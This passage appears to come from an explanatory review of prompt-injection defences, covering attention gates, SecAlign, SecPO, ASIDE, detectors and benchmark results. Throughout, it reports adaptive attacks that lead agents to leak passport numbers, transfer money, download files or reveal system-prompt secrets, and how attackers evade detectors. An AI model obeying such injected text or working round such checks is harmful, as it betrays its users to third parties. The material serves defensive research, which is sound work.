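HoS uses the same kind of training examples and the same formula as SecAlign, but training can change only the gates, while SecAlign adjusts 349 million parameters for Llama. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the difference between retraining a model broadly and giving it a narrow mechanism for handling sources.

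### When the attacker can adapt

For the black-box test, Shilov and colleagues trained language models to write injections, rewarding them when an injection worked against a particular target. They tested these attackers on 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call was the one the attacker wanted. The last column gives the results of the most successful trained attacker against each model.

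| Model and defence | Success of fixed injections | Success of the strongest trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HoS | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 16% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HoS | 0% | 1% |

The fixed injections did not reveal the differences between the three versions of GPT-OSS-20B. HoS also did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model. The best attacker succeeded against Luna 36% of the time.

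The 10% success rate may understate what a persistent attacker could do. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, while one trained against HoS reached 3%. The researchers suggest that the second attacker succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. The result also depends on how long the model reasons. At GPT-OSS-20B's low reasoning setting, the best attacker succeeded 36% of the time against HoS and 82% against SecAlign.

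White-box attacks were harder to stop. The researchers used an AI system to improve an existing attack over 50 rounds, aiming it at HoS. The table shows how much computation per case an attack needed to succeed on half of the cases against GPT-OSS-20B, in units of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. AgentDojo tests agents on banking, travel and office tasks.

| Test | No defence and SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|
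| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 | 6 |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 | 3.0 |

HoS roughly tripled the budget the attack needed but did not prevent it. With a budget of 10 units per case, the attack succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent cases against HoS, 95% with no defence and 100% against SecAlign. The version of the attack from before the 50 rounds had succeeded on only 2% against HoS and 31% with no defence, so testing only that version would have made HoS look almost immune.

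The researchers could run the white-box attack on only 20 cases with Llama 3.3 70B. It succeeded on 12 with no defence, 7 with HoS and 6 with SecAlign, but 20 cases are too few to rank the two defences.

### Effects on ordinary work

HoS did little harm to the models' general abilities. MMLU-Pro tests models on difficult exam questions, in this case with five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3% without a defence, 67.2% with HoS, 59.4% with SecAlign and 52.1% with ASIDE. Llama scored 56.3% without a defence and 54.8% with HoS, but 16.1% with SecAlign, because the SecAlign version often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

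SecAlign caused similar confusion in conversations. In one, a user asked about Thai food and then asked how to make chocolate chip cookies, and the model wrote a pad thai recipe. When the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model went back to the recipe. Shilov and colleagues suspect that broad retraining on single exchanges taught the model shortcuts tied to that format, and they expect more varied data to help.

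On agent tasks, the balance between security and usefulness depends on how strongly HoS is trained. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B with two HoS settings and one of several SecAlign settings. AgentDyn is a set of shopping, coding and everyday tasks. "Completed" is the share of the user's tasks the agent finished.

| Defence | AgentDojo: completed, no attack | AgentDojo: completed, under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completed, under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
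|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| SecAlign | 60.0% | 56.6% | 2.2% | 53.6% | 13.6% |
| HoS, milder gates | 65.3% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| HoS, stronger gates | 63.2% | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| ASIDE | 9.5% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

HoS has a clear advantage on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn its lowest attack success rate comes with a large drop in completed tasks. The drop was larger for Llama, which, without any attack, completed 33.7% of AgentDyn tasks with no defense, 41.7% with SecAlign and 18.3% with HoS.

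ASIDE's zeros don't show that it is secure, because the model had largely lost the ability to use tools. It obtained no tool output on 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks. When asked to work through an online to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list and then stopped.

The extra training data does not explain this failure. In a smaller-scale version of the training, a model without the rotation completed 64.2% of the tasks, and one with it completed 8.4%. Most failures also came before the model received any outside text to rotate. The damage therefore probably comes from how the model's weights changed while it learned to process rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues had designed and tested ASIDE for single exchanges, without tools.

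The full HoS defence makes the model less likely to obey an injection, but also less likely to warn the user about it. GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported injected instructions in emails 11.0% of the time without gates and 3.1% of the time with all the gates active. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more to it. With only the gates on that minority active, the model reported the instructions 28.2% of the time.

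### Better training without new structure

SecAlign is no longer the strongest defence based on training. Chen and colleagues report that recent adaptive attacks on it succeed more than 95% of the time. They trace part of the weakness to the formula above, which compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the injected prompt, where the original is easily fooled. Their method, SecPO, instead computes π₀ on the same prompt without the injection. It also trains on much stronger injections, chosen from up to 240 candidates per example.

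One adaptive attack on AgentDojo, given 800 attempts per task, had a success rate of 8.8% against SecPO and 78.8% against SecAlign. SecPO used a newer base model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. No one appears to have compared SecPO directly with HoS, so HoS's lead over SecAlign does not show that gates are better than the best available training. Developers could also combine gates with training.

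### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (June 2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can completely prevent prompt injection in a standard model. They require certain decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to memory, to depend only on what untrusted text means, and not on its spelling, encoding or other features that leave the meaning unchanged.

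The argument has three steps. The first concerns how well anyone could identify a text's source from the model's internal numbers. Let P be the distribution of these numbers for trusted text and Q the distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

summed over every possible value z. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. When both sources are equally common, the best possible classifier has an error rate of

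½(1 − TV).

For example, suppose the only evidence is a single word. The words "the", "must" and "sale" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in trusted text, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in untrusted text. Then TV is ½(0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and even the best classifier is wrong 35% of the time.

In the second step, Pant and colleagues observe that a useful model must give some attention to untrusted text, which therefore becomes an input to its decisions. In the third step, they note that a message can be reworded or encoded in unlimited ways, but training covers only a finite number. They conclude that a model with shared embeddings cannot meet the requirement perfectly.

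### Which steps hold

The first step is sound for raw embeddings. In a standard model, "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so the distributions must overlap. Pant and colleagues found that 62–82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages, depending on the tokenizer.

However, a model's decisions depend on hidden states, which also reflect role tags, position and surrounding words. The paper assumes without proof that these hidden states overlap. As support, it reports a measure of the distance between the hidden states of system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, which was 0.61 at the start, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. A finite distance of this kind does not show that two distributions overlap, since two completely separate ones can have the same value. The system prompts and user messages also differ in both content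 and source.

Other evidence is mixed. Ye and colleagues found that user-style text inside tool tags has hidden states much like those of real user messages, which supports the assumption. But Zverev and colleagues could reliably, though not perfectly, separate instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers of a standard model. An overlap in hidden states is therefore plausible for current models, but it depends on the particular model and does not follow from shared embeddings.

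The third step has a larger gap. Correct answers on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee correct answers on all others, but this does not imply that the model must fail on some, as the proof concludes. Interval bounds, for example, can prove that a network with ordinary shared embeddings gives the same answer for more versions of a text than any training set could hold. Such proofs are based on the network's weights, not its performance on examples, though they cover only limited sets of edits to small classifiers.

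The requirement also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every injected order, however worded, would meet the requirement because its decisions would depend only on meaning. So would an agent that never called a tool. The paper gives good reasons to distrust a defence that has only passed tests, but it does not prove that prompt injection is unavoidable.

### Whether role embeddings and gates escape it

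Pant and colleagues exempt models that label every token's source in a way outside text cannot alter, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE removes the overlap in the first step because data tokens and instruction tokens start with different embeddings. By the same reasoning, ISE removes it too, but ISE barely reduced attacks in Zverev and colleagues' tests. A model still has to learn during training to act on the source labels.

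The other two steps apply to these designs as much as to a standard model. Rotated tokens still enter the same attention calculation as the user's request, and so do tokens behind an HoS gate, because σ(g) is never exactly zero. HoS did improve the model's internal record of sources: in GPT-OSS-20B, a classifier like Ye and colleagues' recognised tool output more accurately and mistook injected commands for user text less often. But the white-box attack still succeeded, which confirms that the separation is incomplete.

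### The price of a hard barrier

A gate of zero would stop untrusted text from influencing the model, but the model could not then summarise a web page or read an email. Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly the model loses its usefulness by reducing attention to untrusted text equally in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, without any training. The first column gives the factor that multiplies the weight of untrusted text relative to other text, and completed tasks are those the model finished while under attack.

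| Weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.04 | 22.6% | Below 0.4% | 2.7% | Below 0.4% |

A mild reduction made attacks less successful and helped the agent complete more tasks, because injections distracted it less often. At the strongest setting, attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent almost never completed its tasks either. Learned gates worked much better because they let the attention heads that need outside text keep reading it. With them, the agent completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks, and the attack success rate was 1.1%.

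The barrier can also go outside the model, in software that checks each tool call against a fixed policy. The model can then read everything, and the check blocks an injected order to send money. As Shilov and colleagues point out, this does not stop an injection that only changes what the model writes, such as one that biases a summary.

### Who decides what is trusted

ISE, ASIDE, HoS and SecAlign all require someone outside the model to label the trusted and untrusted parts of the input. An email service can do this easily by marking the user's request as instructions and every message in the inbox as data. Chen and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of the problem, which excludes cases where the agent has to decide for itself what to trust.

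A single web page can contain both trusted and untrusted text. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Shilov and colleagues marked buttons and other fixed parts of the page as trusted, and posts, titles and links that users could write as untrusted. If the software labels a malicious post as trusted, HoS has no basis for reducing the post's weight.

Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions from outside sources, such as the steps for installing a software package. Labelling those steps as data makes the agent less likely to follow them, but labelling them as instructions gives their author the user's authority.

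## Detecting injected instructions

Developers can apply ASIDE, SecAlign and Heads of Security only to models whose weights they control. A detector is a separate program, so it also works with models they access through a paid service. The detector may be a trained classifier, a second language model instructed to look for attacks, or a fixed rule.

### Input checks and output checks

An input check scans the incoming material, and an output check examines what the main model is about to write or do. In the earlier example, where an email agent's inbox contains an order to transfer money, an input check searches the messages for the order. An output check can compare the proposed transfer with the user's request.

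An input check can run at the same time as the main model, so it adds little delay. An output check has to wait for the model's response, but it can stop a harmful action even if nothing in the inbox looked suspicious.

Most trained detectors estimate the probability that a text contains an attack and block the text if that probability is at least some threshold t. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set t for three published input detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection. When he kept t fixed and varied the kind of attack, the share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

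On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks at least a 99% probability of being safe. Sending only the borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore have caught few of these attacks.

### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compares several detectors on Gemini 2.0. In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation, and an injection in the invitation tells Gemini to copy the user's passport number into the calendar entry. Three attack programs, Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP, repeatedly revise the injection based on Gemini's responses.

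The researchers set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless texts. They also tried two language models as classifiers. One checked the retrieved text together with Gemini's response. The other checked whether Gemini's proposed action was plausible given only the user's request.

In the rows with a detector, the first figure is the success rate of injections prepared against undefended Gemini 2.0, and the second is the rate for injections optimised with the detector in place. The last row is for attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on injections.

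| Model and defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, none | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0, perplexity filter | 65.4%, 75.0% | 97.8%, 68.0% | 99.8%, 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, classifier reading the retrieved text | 68.2%, 5.0% | 0.4%, 14.8% | 37.6%, 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.0, classifier comparing request and action | 0.2%, 0% | 0.4%, 0.4% | 0.4%, 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarial training only | 59.6% | 0% | 94.6% |

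Some adaptive attacks did worse than the static ones, probably because a defended model gives a search program poor guidance. A real attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher figure in each cell is the fairer measure. By that measure, the perplexity filter was almost useless against two of the three attacks. The classifier that read the retrieved text still let 68.2% of Actor-Critic attacks succeed.

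The output check did best, with no attack succeeding more than 3.0% of the time. The user had asked only for a summary, so any attempt to change the calendar was out of place. Detection is harder when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If the user asks an agent to forward some emails, forwarding them to the wrong person can look plausible. The researchers did not measure how often the output check raised false alarms, and they warn that both classifiers are probably overfitted to this simple setting.

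False alarms were a serious problem for the classifier that read the retrieved text. In earlier tests with two versions of Gemini 1.5, it flagged 31.1% and 82.1% of harmless email summaries. However, these emails were spam, and the classifier was built on a model trained to recognise unsafe content, so it might flag fewer ordinary emails.

Google's researchers also tried a detector that looks for unusual attention patterns in the model. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, it detected 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor-Critic attacks, with a 10% false positive rate.

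Adversarial training completely stopped Beam Search in the calendar test but hardly affected TAP. The training had not included the calendar tool. In a similar test with an email tool that the training had included, the three attacks succeeded 40.8%, 4.2% and 53.6% of the time. The table does not isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers think made fluent attacks harder to prevent through training.

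Google also used the output check to select training examples in which the model ignored the injection and carried on with the user's request.

### Injections from real websites

Web pages are harder to check than calendar invitations because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pages with injections, including 32,187 taken from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page has a copy without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts usually go with attacks.

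The benchmark, published in October 2026, provides every page in four views: the page's HTML code, a simplified text version in Markdown, an accessibility tree (a structured outline of the kind that screen readers use), and a screenshot.

The researchers trained two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. One reads the three text views and the other reads screenshots. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training adds a penalty to the ordinary classification error:

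λ log(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))).

Here f is the detector's score, m is the desired gap between the two scores, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty shrinks as the attacked page's score rises further above its copy's.

The table shows results on the other 9,175 pairs. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, then the false positive rate. The share caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates, using the fact that half of the pages contain an injection. It is approximate for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to judge some pages.

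| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0%, 1.4% | 93.8%, 7.4% | 91.9%, 5.8% | 92.8%, 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5%, 14.3% | 96.7%, 15.1% | 96.1%, 13.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80%, 4.0% | 77%, 3.8% | 77%, 4.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2%, 45.9% | 88.0%, 33.3% | 90.1%, 26.4% | 83.2%, 28.1% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more attacks than BrowseSafe-Guard in two of the three text views, but it flagged at least twice as many clean pages in all three. The small text detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading commercial models.

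BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. The researchers' method of finding attacks may also favour detectors in general. They started with pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases, then kept those that several language models agreed were attacks. The collection therefore probably under-represents injections that current detectors do not recognise.

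A stricter threshold reduced BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate on Markdown from 7.4% to 0.9%, but its detection rate fell from 93.8% to about 84%. If one page in a hundred contained an injection, about 11% of its alarms would be correct at the looser threshold and 49% at the stricter one.

Chen and colleagues then put the detector in front of an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour.

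| Measure | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector made attacks take more time and resources, but it did not stop a persistent attacker. It also prevented the agent from completing about one in fifteen ordinary tasks.

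Even so, a separate check can catch injections that the agent follows. The researchers tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model at least partly followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked only to classify the page. A model that can identify an injection may therefore still follow one while working on something else.

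### When the attacker adapts

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Four are detectors. PromptGuard and PIGuard classify the text that an agent's tools return. DataSentinel uses a secret and MELON uses a hidden second run of the agent, and both raise an alarm when the incoming text disturbs the expected result. The other three defences are two ways of rewording the prompt and Meta SecAlign, a trained model that succeeded SecAlign.

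For each defence, the researchers recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The averages combine detectors with a trained model, so they cannot be used to compare the two approaches. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the strongest defences against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

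Part of the increase may come from the choice of test cases. The static attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 points instead of 20.1. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also found that adaptive attacks were more successful. It tested twelve defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

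He and colleagues argue that these defences are unreliable because they judge whether a text resembles known injections, and attackers can word an injection in too many ways. They propose checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection. Google's output check applied the same idea from outside the model, whereas He and colleagues trained the agent to reason about the user's task before acting. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on another.

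### Pop-ups and false alarms

A November 2026 test shows that catching every attack can have serious drawbacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put malicious pop-ups on copies of ten websites. They counted an agent as compromised if it downloaded a file, typed in login details or granted a permission as the attacker wanted.

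The two agents used the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and other interactive elements. Without a detector, the pop-ups compromised them in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs. WARD-2B, an existing detector, made little difference, so the researchers retrained it on their attack pages.

| Measure | Screenshot agent | Agent with page elements |
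|---|---|---|
| Compromised, original detector | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| Compromised, retrained detector | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, original detector | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, retrained detector | 38.9% | 76.7% |

The harmless pop-ups used the same page designs, but with legitimate notices and no malicious content behind them. Retraining seems to have made the detector more likely to flag pop-ups in general. On harmless pop-ups from a different collection, its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%. An agent that stops this often at ordinary notices would be little use on many websites.

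The total variation distance from the inseparability argument also limits this trade-off. The share of attacks that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the distance between its inputs from attacks and those from harmless pages. If the two kinds of pop-up looked identical to the detector, catching every attack would mean flagging every harmless pop-up. To reduce both missed attacks and false positives, the detector needs evidence that distinguishes the two kinds, such as where a button leads.

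The 0% compromise rate may also be too low, because the detector was trained on the attack pages and the researchers do not report any attack adapted to the retrained detector.

Checking actions can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction, which uses a language model to judge whether each proposed action fits the user's task. It reduced the rate of compromise by static pop-ups to 60.9% for the screenshot agent and 70.4% for the other agent. On harmless pages, some of which had a cookie notice, it raised an alarm in 5 of 60 runs for the screenshot agent and 43 of 60 for the other.

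### Where detection works well

Unlike a redesigned model, a detector works with closed models, and a company can update it without retraining the main model. The company can also log what the detector flags, which helps staff study new attacks. Chen and colleagues drew on about 603,000 pages that a detector had flagged while a browsing agent was in use.

Quick updates matter because attacks keep changing. At the end of 2025, the live-website injections in *BrowseSafe++* covered 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal. By September 2026, they covered 614.

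Output checks work particularly well when the defender knows exactly which information must stay secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot using Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack program posing as a user tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies.

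One study tested an output filter, written in ordinary code, that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. With the filter in place, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. An input check in the same study, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, allowed a severe leak by round 39. When the researchers combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks still leaked something, although none revealed a secret.

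This task suits an output check because the list of secrets is short and the defender has it in advance. An attacker can word a request in many ways, but the filter only has to compare the reply with that list. The filter is not a language model, so no message can persuade it to make an exception. A random-looking access token is unlikely to appear in a harmless reply, so a filter that searched only for the secrets should raise few false alarms. The defender has no such list for most harmful actions. For example, a fraudulent bank transfer can differ from a legitimate one only in that the user did not ask for it.

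The zero-leak result applies only to exact copies of a secret. The researchers used the same kind of exact matching to block replies and to count leaks, so a reply that revealed a secret in other words could have gone unblocked and uncounted. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the security-testing company Swept AI, also advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible, because a model cannot reveal a password it never receives.
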